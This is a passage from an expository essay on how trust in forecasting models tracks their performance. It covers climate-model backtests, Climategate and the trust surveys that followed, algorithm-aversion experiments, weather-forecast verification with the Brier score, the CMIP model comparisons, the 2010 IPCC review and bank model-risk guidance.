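The measured excess also depends on which years are compared. Hausfather's 2017 comparison found that scenario B's excess was only about 30%, because it started in 1970 and so included 18 years that Hansen's group had already seen.

One of the remaining misses is partly due to the method. Scenario C assumed that forcing would stop rising after 2000. The model's oceans were still warming in response to earlier forcing, so the temperature kept rising with almost no added forcing, and the ratio of warming to forcing came out too high. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist and one of Hausfather's co-authors, acknowledges in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the correction works badly in this case.

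The 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider left out some effects of the upper atmosphere and of water vapour, which made the climate seem far less sensitive to CO₂ than it is. Schneider pointed out the error in 1975 and published a much more accurate projection with a colleague in 1981.

### How much the adjustment proves

The rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections makes the adjustment look more helpful than it was. The average skill score was 0.69 both before and after. The adjustment greatly improved the scores of projections that had assumed far too much forcing, but it lowered the scores of several from the 1970s. It also adds uncertainty, because nobody knows the real forcing exactly, and a wider margin makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection counted as consistent even though its adjusted skill score of 0.51 had an uncertainty range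 of −0.11 to 0.94.

Some early projections were right about the temperature partly by luck. The models of the 1970s generally ignored the delay caused by the oceans, so they warmed too quickly in response to forcing. They also left out gases other than CO₂, which made their forcing too low. A response 50% too strong would exactly cancel a forcing one-third too weak, and errors of this kind nearly cancelled in J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection. The accuracy of such projections, like that of the economic forecasts Karl Brunner criticised, doesn't confirm the theory behind them.

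Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, disputes the favourable reading of this record. In comments under Schmidt's article, he agrees that nobody should blame Hansen for failing to predict emissions, but says the 1988 forecasts still predicted too much warming. He had also argued in 2008 that Hansen's projection and four successive IPCC projections couldn't all be right, because they disagreed with one another.

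Pielke has a point about the wide margins, which allow projections that disagree with each other to pass the same test. The relevant score also depends on how a projection is used. A city that wanted to know in 1988 how warm 2017 would be needed a projection with both the right emissions and the right physics, so 10 out of 17 is the relevant result. A government deciding whether to cut emissions needed to know how the climate would respond to different amounts of them, so 14 out of 17 is more relevant.

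The projections also erred in both directions. By Hausfather's 2017 figures, the IPCC projected warming about 17% faster than observed in 1990 and 8% faster in 2007, but 28% slower in 1995 and 14% slower in 2001. This is a better record than that of the economists' equations in Cooper's contest or banks' VaR in the financial crisis, though climate modellers had an easier task in one respect. Greenhouse gases have pushed the temperature steadily upwards since the 1970s, whereas an economist has to predict turning points.

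### Beyond the global average

All these scores cover only the average temperature at the Earth's surface. A model can get that average right even if it makes large regional errors, as long as they cancel out. A 2019 review by Veronika Eyring and colleagues, which a reader quotes under Schmidt's article, lists several errors that many models share. These models produce a second band of heavy rain in the tropical Pacific, south of the equator, that doesn't exist. They make the Amazon too dry and many land surfaces too hot and dry in summer. They also misjudge the size and frequency of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that affects weather around the world.

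Someone planning a reservoir in Brazil therefore can't trust a model's local rainfall projections just because its global temperature projections were accurate. The rainfall projections need their own backtest. Even for global temperature, the warming so far is compatible with a fairly wide range of future warming, as Hausfather pointed out in 2017. The projections with the longest records also come from models that nobody uses any more.

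The newer models in the IPCC's 2013 report simulated warming about 16% faster than observed since 1970. Part of the gap arose because modellers usually report air temperatures everywhere, while observations over the oceans are of the water's surface temperature. When the same types of temperature were compared, the excess was 9%. Hausfather cites research that attributes the rest to natural variation in the Pacific, small volcanic eruptions and a weaker sun than the modellers had assumed.

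The next generation of models, built for the IPCC's 2021 report, included several with a sensitivity above 5 °C. Some of these also simulated too much warming over recent decades. Earlier IPCC reports had mostly averaged the models with equal weight. For the 2021 report, the IPCC instead combined the models with evidence from observed warming and ancient climates, estimated a likely sensitivity of 2.5 to 4 °C, and adjusted its temperature projections to match. In 2022 Hausfather, Schmidt and three other scientists warned that many researchers studying the effects of climate change were still using the simple average, which exaggerated those effects.

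This correction was warranted and unusually precise. Scientists lowered their trust in particular models for a particular use, but kept using them for questions where the models' high sensitivity mattered less. Researchers who kept using the plain average after 2021 were overtrusting it, because the evidence against it was public.

The heat since 2023 raised the opposite worry, that models might underestimate the rate of warming. According to the World Meteorological Organization, 2023 was about 1.45 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century and 2024 about 1.55 °C warmer. Schmidt wrote in 2024 that the previous year had been about 0.2 °C warmer than climate scientists had expected when it began, and that they couldn't fully explain the difference. Both years were still within the range of the models' long-term projections. An error of 0.2 °C is serious for a one-year forecast, but a couple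 of hot years aren't enough to show that the models' long-term trend is wrong.

### The emails and the inquiries

In November 2009, a scandal broke over emails stolen from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, a small group best known for its record of past temperatures. Critics mainly accused its scientists of manipulating that record, misusing tree-ring data, interfering with the review of rival papers and withholding data, rather than attacking the projections of climate models.

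*The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010), conducted for the university, concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. The reviewers also downloaded weather-station data from public sources, wrote their own program in less than two days, and got results similar to those of other independent groups. They needed no information from the unit, so the unit could hardly have been hiding a different answer.

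Russell and colleagues were more critical of a graph that the unit had supplied for a 1999 report. Phil Jones, the unit's director, had written in an email about a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in some tree-ring data, which stopped following the rise in measured temperatures in recent decades. The reviewers accepted that scientists may cut such a series short or join it to other data, but they found the graph misleading because nobody had explained this. They also described a consistent lack of openness and found evidence that someone might have deleted emails to keep them from future information requests.

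A committee of the British Parliament had reached a similar view in March 2010. Its members criticised a "culture of withholding information" at the unit but considered the research "untarnished" (Physics Today, *UK parliament confirms climate science, deplores secrecy*, 2010). They called on climate scientists to publish their raw data and detailed methods (UK Parliament, *Climate science 'must become more transparent'*, 2010).

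Critics did not accept these verdicts. In *Climategate Inquiries*, a report published by a campaign group, Montford argues that the British inquiries were hurried and that their organisers took too little care to choose balanced and independent panels. This criticism could weaken the findings about the scientists' honesty, which depend on the panels' judgement. It matters much less for the temperature record, because anyone can repeat the reviewers' calculation.

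So the emails justified some loss of trust in the unit's openness and in that one graph, but they gave people very little reason to doubt that the world had warmed, and almost none to doubt the models. The scoring of past projections doesn't depend on the unit, since NASA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and Berkeley Earth supplied three of the five temperature records.

### Two sets of surveys

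*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compares two surveys of American adults from an online panel that a polling company had recruited to represent the whole population. The first covered 2,164 adults in October and November 2008, and the second covered 1,001 around New Year 2010, about a month after the Climategate emails reached the mainstream news. Between the surveys, the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by 9 points, to 74%. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%.

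In the 2010 survey, 29% of people had heard of the emails, and about a quarter had followed the story at least a little. Of those who had followed it, 53% said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43% reported no change and 5% said it had raised their trust. In this group, 80% of conservatives reported less trust, compared with 9% of liberals. The best single predictor of reduced trust was a strongly individualistic outlook, which tends to go with opposition to government action on climate, followed by conservative ideology.

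Jon Krosnick of Stanford University concluded that the emails had hardly mattered. Krosnick's polls used a different question: "How much do you trust the things that scientists say about the environment" (*Question Wording*, Political Psychology Research Group, Stanford University). People could answer completely, a lot, a moderate amount, a little or not at all. The table shows the share who answered at least "a moderate amount" in several polls that used this question.

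| Date of poll | At least moderate trust |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 72% |
| 2008 | 68% |
| 17–29 November 2009 | 70% |
| 10–13 December 2009 | About 59% |
| 1–7 June 2010 | 71% |
| Late 2012 | About 70% |
| 2020 | 74% |

In March 2010 Krosnick cited the rise from 68% to 70% as evidence that the emails had had "no meaningful impact" on confidence (Shwartz, 2010, *Majority of Americans continue to believe that global warming is real*). It was too early to say, because the interviews took place while the emails were leaking out and many respondents couldn't have known about them. The June figure, from *Large majority of Americans still believe in global warming, Stanford poll finds* (2010), is much better evidence because the story had been in the news for months by then.

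The low figure for December comes from a poll by ABC News and the Washington Post. Leiserowitz and colleagues mention it in a note, as an 11-point fall from the November poll two weeks earlier. Each poll had about 1,000 respondents, so the margin of error on the difference is 4 to 5 points, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Trust may really have dipped in the weeks when the story was biggest and then recovered by June. But different organisations ran the two polls, and differences in how they find and question people can also shift results by several points.

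Press reports of the December poll gave different levels of distrust depending on how they defined it. Cohen and Agiesta (2009), in the Washington Post, reported that four in ten Americans had little or no trust in what scientists said about the environment. ABC News' *Fewer, Still Most, Back Regulations on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009) put distrust in the same poll at 56%, apparently using a broader definition. By its count, distrust had risen 7 points in a year and a half, entirely among Republicans and people who leaned towards them.

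### Why the surveys disagree

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed people soon after the scandal. Krosnick ran only one survey well after it, in June. A short dip would produce both results, and data on web searches fit this explanation. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) describes a study in which searches rose sharply after the emails became news but soon returned to their previous level.

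The questions also measured different things. Someone who distrusts scientists on global warming may still trust them on water pollution, and would count as distrustful in the survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues but perhaps not in Krosnick's. When a later poll used Krosnick's question, most news stories described the least trusting 30% as people who "don't trust science". Legal Planet's *Attitudes toward climate change and environmental science* (2012) pointed out that the question was only about the environment.

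A third difference is the starting point. Leiserowitz and colleagues measured the fall in trust from the autumn of 2008, and over the following year unemployment rose from 6.6% to 10% and news coverage of climate change shrank. Belief in global warming had also fallen by 8 points in an ABC News and Washington Post poll taken earlier in November 2009, before the emails became public.

Krosnick blamed the fall in belief on the weather, an explanation that does not depend on the emails. Worldwide, 2008 had been the coldest year since 2000, and people who distrusted scientists seemed to rely on their own impressions. Leiserowitz and colleagues doubted that weather could explain most of the fall, since November 2009 was the third-warmest November on record in the United States.

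The two groups' estimates of the emails' direct effect were closer than their conclusions suggest. In the survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues, about 13% of all adults said that the story had reduced their trust. In Krosnick's June survey, 9% of adults remembered the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. Both figures may overstate the effect, because people who already distrusted climate scientists could give those answers without having changed their minds. About a third of Americans remembered the story in June, but 71% of them couldn't recall any details, according to Stanford University.

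However, the stable average can hide groups moving in opposite directions. Cohen and Agiesta reported that the share of Republicans with little or no trust doubled between April 2007 and December 2009, to 58%, while Democrats hardly changed. Much of that rise may have come before the emails. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that overall trust was 76% in May 2011, slightly higher than just after the scandal, but that distrust was growing among conservatives and individualists.

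### Distrust without a failed model

Climate models fit the trust cycle worst of the four cases. There is little evidence that the public overtrusted them before 2009. None of these surveys included a question about models, and people who believed the models' projections of global warming were mostly right to do so. Overtrust is easier to find in narrower uses, such as relying on a model's rainfall projections for one region or including models known to overestimate warming in an average.

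A scandal exposed secrecy at a unit that studied past temperatures, but it did not expose a failure of the climate models, whose projections were performing well. Some people who followed the story lost too much trust in scientists, if they took a misleading graph and some withheld data as proof that global warming was invented. The loss was mainly among people whose politics already inclined them to doubt global warming, and average trust returned to its earlier level within about seven months.

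Early doubts about the models were more reasonable. In 1981 Hansen's group considered climate sensitivities from 1.4 to 5.6 °C, so a careful reader had good physical reasons to expect warming but could still doubt any particular amount. That doubt became harder to defend as temperature measurements came in and the models' record improved. Many people kept it anyway, so their distrust became too high even though no model failure had caused it.

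## Experiments: how people revise their trust after a model errs

Nobody can say exactly how much the stolen emails contributed to the fall in trust in climate scientists, and the other three cases have the same problem. Experiments avoid it by randomly assigning who sees a model's mistakes. But to tell whether people then trust the model too little, the experimenter also needs to know how much their trust should fall.

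### How much one failure should change an estimate

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate how often a model will fail badly. With no record to go on, she guesses 10% a year, and she holds that guess about as firmly as if she had watched the model for ten years and seen one failure. Statisticians call this starting belief a Beta(1, 9) prior. The 1 stands for the imagined year with a failure and the 9 for the imagined years without one. Real years then add to the imagined ones:

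estimated yearly failure rate = (1 + failures) ÷ (10 + years observed)

After 20 years without a failure, the regulator's estimate is 1/30, or 3.3%. If the model fails in the next year, her estimate should nearly double, to 2/31, or 6.5%. She would be overcorrecting if she raised it to 30%.

This conclusion doesn't depend on how firmly she held her first guess. If she had held it ten times as firmly, the failure would have moved her estimate from 8.3% to 9.1%. With any Beta prior whose mean is 10%, the estimate after 20 good years and one bad one is below 10%.

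If markets have changed so much that the 20 good years are no longer relevant, she should drop them, and the estimate becomes 2/11, or 18%. The formula also treats all failures alike, although some reveal much more than others about what is wrong with a model. A steep fall in trust can therefore be warranted, but the number of failures alone doesn't justify it.

### Betting on a model after seeing it err

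*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on this question, five studies in which people could earn money by forecasting real outcomes.

| Study | Participants | What they forecast | Alternative to the model | Pay for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361, in a laboratory | How MBA students ranked in their class, in percentiles | Their own forecasts | $1 for each of ten forecasts within 5 percentiles |
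| 2 | 206, in a laboratory | Same as study 1 | Their own forecasts | One of three payment rules, up to $10 |
| 3a | 410, online | How US states ranked by number of airline passengers | Their own forecast | $1 for an exact forecast, 15 cents less for each rank of error |
| 3b | 1,036, online | Same as study 3a | Their own forecast | Same as study 3a |
| 4 | 354, in a laboratory | Same as study 1 | Another participant's forecasts | Same as study 1 |

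In every study except study 2, the researchers randomly divided people into four groups before the paid round. One group saw 10 or 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results. Another saw the human's forecasts and the results, a third saw both sets of forecasts and the results, and a fourth saw nothing. Everyone in study 2 saw both sets. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their pay.

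The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies. Their average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the student forecasts and 90–97% larger in the airline passenger forecasts. Even so, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Kluver, in a review also called *Algorithm Aversion*, puts the share choosing the model at roughly 60–70% among people who hadn't seen it perform and 20–40% among those who had. These figures fit the student forecasts best. *Replication report resources*, a set of teaching notes, puts the gap for airline passengers at only about 14 percentage points and reports that a 2021 replication by Jung and Seiter found a similar gap.

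People who saw both sets of forecasts had the best evidence, and 83% of them saw the model beat the human in the practice round. They were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. Among only those who had seen the model win, the difference remained statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the test.

### Reliance fell further than trust

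These choices look like overcorrection, though participants' estimates of each forecaster's accuracy make that less clear. The table compares the estimates of two groups from study 1 with the actual results, derived from the average bonus each forecaster would have earned.

| Share of forecasts within 5 percentiles | Estimate by people who had seen neither | Estimate by people who had seen both | Actual |
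|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| Participant | 37% | 32% | 14% |

People who had seen both forecasters trusted the model less than people who had seen neither, but they still believed it was about twice as accurate as it was. On average, they expected the model to be right more often than they would be by 5 points, close to the true gap of 4, yet most of them bet on themselves. In study 1, then, seeing the model err only partly corrected people's excess trust in it, but made them rely on it too little.

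Study 3b also gives some evidence that people overcorrect their trust. People who had seen both forecasters thought the model missed by 6.5 ranks on average, when it actually missed by about 4.4. People who had seen neither guessed 5.1. But in study 3a, which used the same task and question, people who had seen both estimated the model's error more favorably than those who had seen neither.

### Preferring algorithms before they err

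Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem at first to contradict all this. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. Half of them read that an algorithm had produced it and half that it came from other people. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

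Someone who went from 143 to 153 pounds would have moved halfway to the advice, giving it a weight of 50%. The average weight people gave the advice was 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Logg and colleagues got similar results for predictions of songs' chart positions and of romantic attraction. When they asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected the opposite.

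Both findings can hold because one concerns trust before people see an algorithm err and the other concerns trust afterwards. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. When the team reused the airline task without showing anyone how the model had performed, 66% chose the model over themselves and 88% chose it over another person. In the 2015 studies, too, people who had seen no forecasts had more confidence in the model than in the human. Those studies don't show a general distrust of algorithms, though many later writers have cited them as proof of one. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, also found no such distrust. Her participants judged answers to economics questions and didn't systematically favour those from economists over those from AI chatbots.

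A preference for algorithms isn't necessarily overtrust. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's guesses. Participants would have done best to adopt it completely, but they gave it only 34% weight. The team also tested 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their final forecasts were less accurate than laypeople's.

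### Why a machine's mistake may count for more

Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist, suggests an explanation in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015). If people think an algorithm follows a fixed rule, they can take an error as evidence that the rule is bad and will stay bad, whereas a person who errs might do better next time. This reasoning isn't foolish, and Lombrozo doubts that "aversion" is the right word for it.

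Participants in the 2015 studies did believe that humans were better at learning from mistakes, but they were wrong about this task. In study 2, people's average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles in the practice round to 28.6 in the paid round, while the model's was 22.6 in both. *Algorithm Correction Appreciation*, a conference poster by Sun (2020), reports an experiment in which people regained their trust in an algorithm when both they and the algorithm could learn from their errors. This supports Lombrozo's explanation.

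People may also care too much about the chance of a perfect forecast. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes experiments by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti in which the difference between an exact forecast and one off by 2 mattered more to people than the difference between misses of 10 and 12. Suppose, for example, that annoyance grows with the square root of the error. A model that always misses by 4 causes an annoyance of 2 each time. A human who is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 otherwise causes less annoyance on average, about 1.6, even though the human's average error is larger, at 5.

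In these experiments, people also became more likely to choose their own forecasts as the outcome became harder to predict, even though the algorithm used the best possible strategy. Some of them knew the algorithm was more accurate on average but gambled on being exactly right, so their choice doesn't show that they trusted it too little.

### Which method people are used to

In most of these experiments, the human is the familiar option and the algorithm is the new one. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler varied this in two studies with 1,199 people (*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, 2025). One study described a college whose admissions officer or algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. The other described a factory test that had missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. Participants read that either people or algorithms were the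 usual method, then recommended one for future use. The table shows how many recommended the method that had just erred.

| Scenario and usual method | Recommended the person who erred | Recommended the algorithm that erred |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, people usual | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, algorithms usual | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, people usual | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithms usual | 7% | 31% |

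When algorithms were the usual method, the preference for people disappeared in one scenario and reversed in the other. Participants still rated the algorithm's mistakes as more serious, but in the admissions study the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 points on a six-point scale.

Some of this leniency towards the usual method is reasonable. Tariq and colleagues told participants that it had been in use for ten years, that 85% of the industry relied on it and that the whole system depended on it. If those ten years went well, they are evidence that the method is reliable. By the regulator's formula, a failure after ten good years gives an estimate of 2/21, or 9.5%, while a new method that fails in its first year gets 18%. Replacing a method that the whole system depends on is also expensive. The studies therefore show that familiarity matters a great deal, but they don't show how much of its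 effect is bias and how much is reasonable.

### Blatant mistakes

*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) reports four experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make blatant mistakes, meaning errors that even people with little expertise can confidently recognise. Mistakes that were just as large but harder to spot reduced reliance less, both for a model that estimated quantities and for a large language model that helped with reasoning problems. In those two experiments, people responded in much the same way to another person's blatant mistakes. Blatant mistakes also seemed to explain part of the aversion to algorithms when the researchers directly replicated an influential earlier study.

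These results weaken the idea that people are especially intolerant of machines, but the conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much of the earlier findings blatant mistakes can explain. The results also suggest how people could come to trust a model too little or too much. Suppose one model gets 2% of questions wrong, always absurdly, and another gets 10% wrong, always plausibly. Users who count only the mistakes they notice will prefer the second, less accurate model.

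An absurd answer is good evidence against a human expert, because someone who fails at easy questions will usually fail at hard ones. It is weaker evidence against a program, whose strengths may be quite different from a person's. The rule-based programs that gave silly diagnoses in cases just beyond their rules could still be reliable in cases the rules covered. But a user who couldn't tell which cases the rules covered had good reason to be wary.

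### Letting people adjust the forecast

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. They told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. The people who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model.

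People needed little freedom to adjust the model's forecasts. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by less than 5 on average. In a later experiment in the same paper, people who could adjust the forecasts did not lose confidence in the model after it erred. *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, a separate replication, only partly confirmed that such control reduces aversion.

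Economic forecasters have always had this kind of control, because they adjust their equations by hand. That may be one reason the Federal Reserve's staff kept their model after the failures of the 1970s.

### Relying on bad advice

Experiments have also found the opposite error. Logg and colleagues describe work by Dijkstra from the late 1990s in which people considering logic problems agreed more with an argument if they thought it came from an expert system rather than a person. They still preferred the system's advice after seeing it err. Because they were judging arguments rather than choosing whose forecast to bet on, a convincing explanation may have influenced them more than the system's record.

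The experiments on blatant mistakes suggest a more general cause of over-reliance. If people react less to errors that are hard to spot, they will tend to keep following subtly wrong advice. The models behind top-rated mortgage securities are an extreme example, because their error stayed almost invisible until house prices fell. Experience may not fix the problem. After watching ten of the model's forecasts, participants in study 3b expected it to rank about 15 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right.

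### From a short task to an institution

Participants in these experiments typically choose once, minutes after seeing the errors, with a few dollars at stake. *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026) found that people were less willing to use an algorithm when the decision was important, even though the algorithm was recognisably better than a human expert. Because their stakes are small, these experiments may understate how strongly institutions react to a model's errors.

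People might also regain trust in a model over time. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had 87 people make a series of forecasts with an adviser that was good overall but sometimes gave bad advice. The results did not confirm algorithm aversion, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

People in institutions also take cues from one another. *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* (Judek, 2023) reports an experiment in which people's willingness to use an algorithm depended on what they learned about how widely others had adopted it. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes a company whose product allocators received recommendations from one of two algorithms. They accepted more recommendations from the one they couldn't interpret, partly because they knew their peers had developed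 and tested it. They sometimes overruled the algorithm when they could follow its reasoning.

Years of use don't guarantee that an institution will learn how good its model is. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan of the business school ESMT Berlin used a mathematical model to study a person supervising a machine. According to Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, they found that the setting can prevent the supervisor from discovering whether the machine makes better decisions. For example, a doctor who rejects a program's advice to operate never sees how the operation would have gone. Banks don't have this problem with VaR, because they can compare the figure with the day's profit or loss whether or not anyone acted on it.

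The experiments are most useful for explaining how a trust cycle begins. People who have heard that experts built a sophisticated model, but haven't seen its record, tend to expect far too much of it. Many buyers of expert systems were in that position in 1984. The experiments also show that seeing a model err can lead people to choose a worse human forecaster, even when they still think the model is better.

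These experiments explain less about what followed in the historical cases. Academic economists left large models for other models, whereas algorithm aversion would predict a move to human judgement. Many companies stopped using expert systems because they had lost the staff who maintained them. People who distrusted climate projections after 2009 were reacting to a scandal about scientists, and they had no human forecaster of global temperature to turn to instead. None of the experiments followed people for years, so they can't show how long an overcorrection lasts.

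## Before-and-after evidence: institutions that kept trust close to performance

The experiments on trust last minutes, but a weather service or a central bank has to deal with the consequences of its errors for decades. Some institutions routinely record their errors and act on them, and people often credit these routines with keeping trust close to performance. To check this, it helps to ask the same four questions about each routine: what it makes visible, who runs it, what happens after a failure, and what evidence there is that it helped.

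### Weather forecasts and the Brier score

Weather forecasters were scoring their own work before opinion polls existed, but the early scores could mislead when they weren't compared with a simple baseline. In 1884 John Finley, of the US Army's weather service, reported that 96.6% of his tornado forecasts had been right. A critic pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes are rare.

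In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a score for forecasts that give a probability. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. The table shows the calculation for five days in a place where it rains on 40% of days, and compares the forecaster with someone who forecasts 40% every day.

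| Day | Forecast chance of rain | Did it rain? | Forecaster's squared error | Squared error of always saying 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Tuesday | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Wednesday | 30% | No | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Thursday | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Friday | 20% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.158 | 0.28 |

The skill score is 1 − 0.158/0.28, or 0.44, so the forecaster's error was 44% lower than the baseline's. Friday accounts for about four-fifths of the forecaster's total error. Someone who remembered only getting wet on Friday would judge the forecaster much more harshly than the full week justifies.

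The Brier score also penalizes forecasters, on average, for stating more or less confidence than they have. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by saying so. Claiming to be certain of rain worsens the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% worsens it to 0.25.

National forecasting centres calculate scores like these themselves, but they follow common rules from the World Meteorological Organization and exchange the results. Anyone with a rain gauge can check part of the record. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, estimated that forecasts for three to ten days ahead were gaining about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. The US National Hurricane Center's average error in forecasting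 an Atlantic storm's position two days ahead fell from more than 200 nautical miles in the early 1970s to roughly 50 to 60 in recent seasons.

Better satellites and faster computers explain much of the improvement in weather forecasts, but scoring also helped modellers decide which changes to keep. Before switching to a new version of a model, a centre usually runs it beside the old one for months, on the same weather, and compares their scores. Because the old version serves as a control group, these comparisons are some of the best evidence any institution has about the effects of its own changes.

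The same tests let people raise their trust quickly when a new method performs well. In 2023, Google DeepMind's AI model GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecasting system on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which ran that system, began issuing forecasts from its own AI model in February 2025 and kept running the physics-based system alongside it.

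Weather services have had embarrassing failures too. In October 1987 the UK's Met Office badly underestimated a storm that killed 18 people in England. After an inquiry, it set up a national warning service for severe weather the next year. In April 2009 it announced that the country was "odds-on for a barbecue summer", which it put at 65%, and July turned out to be very wet. One miss is weak evidence, since a well-judged 65% forecast is wrong 35% of the time. But the Met Office also knew that it had little skill at forecasting British weather a season ahead, and in March 2010 it stopped issuing seasonal forecasts to the public while continuing the daily ones. Reliance fell only for the forecasts with a poor record.

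It is harder to show that verification kept the public's trust steady. There were no surveys of trust when verification began, so nobody can compare trust before and after. Most people have never seen a Brier score, and they may have learned how far to trust forecasts by comparing them with the weather each day. People can also trust a forecast that somebody has deliberately biased. The statistician Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers mind unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they didn't need, so exaggerating small chances of rain made commercial sense.

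### Shared experiments for climate models

Climate modellers can't check a forecast against the outcome every day, so they compare their models with one another as well as with observations. In the early years, each group chose its own assumptions. If one group projected 2 °C of warming and another projected 3 °C, a reader couldn't tell whether the difference came from the models or from the emissions each group had assumed.

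The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which the World Climate Research Programme started in 1995, removed that ambiguity by giving every group the same experiments. In one, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, which doubles it in about 70 years. In another, it quadruples abruptly and stays there. No one expects either to happen, but because every model receives the same input, any difference in the warming comes from the models. Scientists who did not help build the models can analyse the results, which the groups put in an open archive in a standard format.

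Many models of the 1990s drifted to an unrealistic climate unless modellers added or removed heat and water where the ocean met the atmosphere. These "flux adjustments" were much like the add factors of economic forecasters. Side-by-side comparison exposed which models needed them, and by the mid-2000s most groups had built models that didn't. CMIP doesn't exclude models that do badly, so the IPCC had to allow for overly sensitive ones in 2021, which the CMIP archive had helped scientists spot.

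Later generations of models have generally reproduced the present climate better than earlier ones. CMIP plausibly contributed to this improvement, but its effect has not been measured. Observations and computers improved over the same years, and no group of modellers stayed outside CMIP to serve as a comparison.

It also carries a risk of its own, which is that people read agreement as proof. Many groups borrow code and ideas from each other, so their models share errors. Suppose each of n models has a typical error of 1 °C, and the correlation between any two models' errors is r. The typical error of their average is then

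√(r + (1 − r)/n)

With 20 independent models (r = 0), this is 0.22 °C. If r is 0.5, it is 0.72 °C, and using 100 models instead of 20 only reduces it to 0.71 °C. Treating 20 such related models as independent would understate the uncertainty in the average by a factor of more than three.

### The 2010 review of the IPCC

The IPCC had its own scandal shortly after the East Anglia emails. Its 2007 report had claimed that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 or sooner. The date was far too early, and the claim came from a campaign group's report, not from published research. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010. In March, its chairman and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, a body that represents the world's science academies, to review how the IPCC worked.

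The review, published on 30 August 2010, covered procedures rather than climate science. The committee judged the IPCC's process successful overall but found that reviewers had questioned the glacier claim in draft and that the authors hadn't dealt with their comments properly. It also criticised one of the 2007 summaries for attaching "high confidence" to statements too vague to be proved wrong. It recommended that authors give a probability only where they had enough evidence for one. It also called for an executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy and a stronger role for the editors who check that authors respond to reviewers. Over the next two years the IPCC adopted most of the recommendations, including a procedure for handling reported errors.

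These reforms were sensible and made it harder for an author to ignore a reviewer. But they can't explain why public trust recovered, because in Stanford's polls it had already recovered by early June 2010, almost three months before the review came out.

### Model risk guidance for American banks

After the financial crisis, American regulators tried to make banks question their own models systematically. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It applied to every quantitative model a bank used, from credit scoring to VaR. Each bank was to keep an inventory of its models, including those under development or recently retired. The guidance generally called for validation by people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result.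 They were to examine its theory and data, monitor its performance in use and compare its output with what happened. The bank was also to review every model at least once a year.

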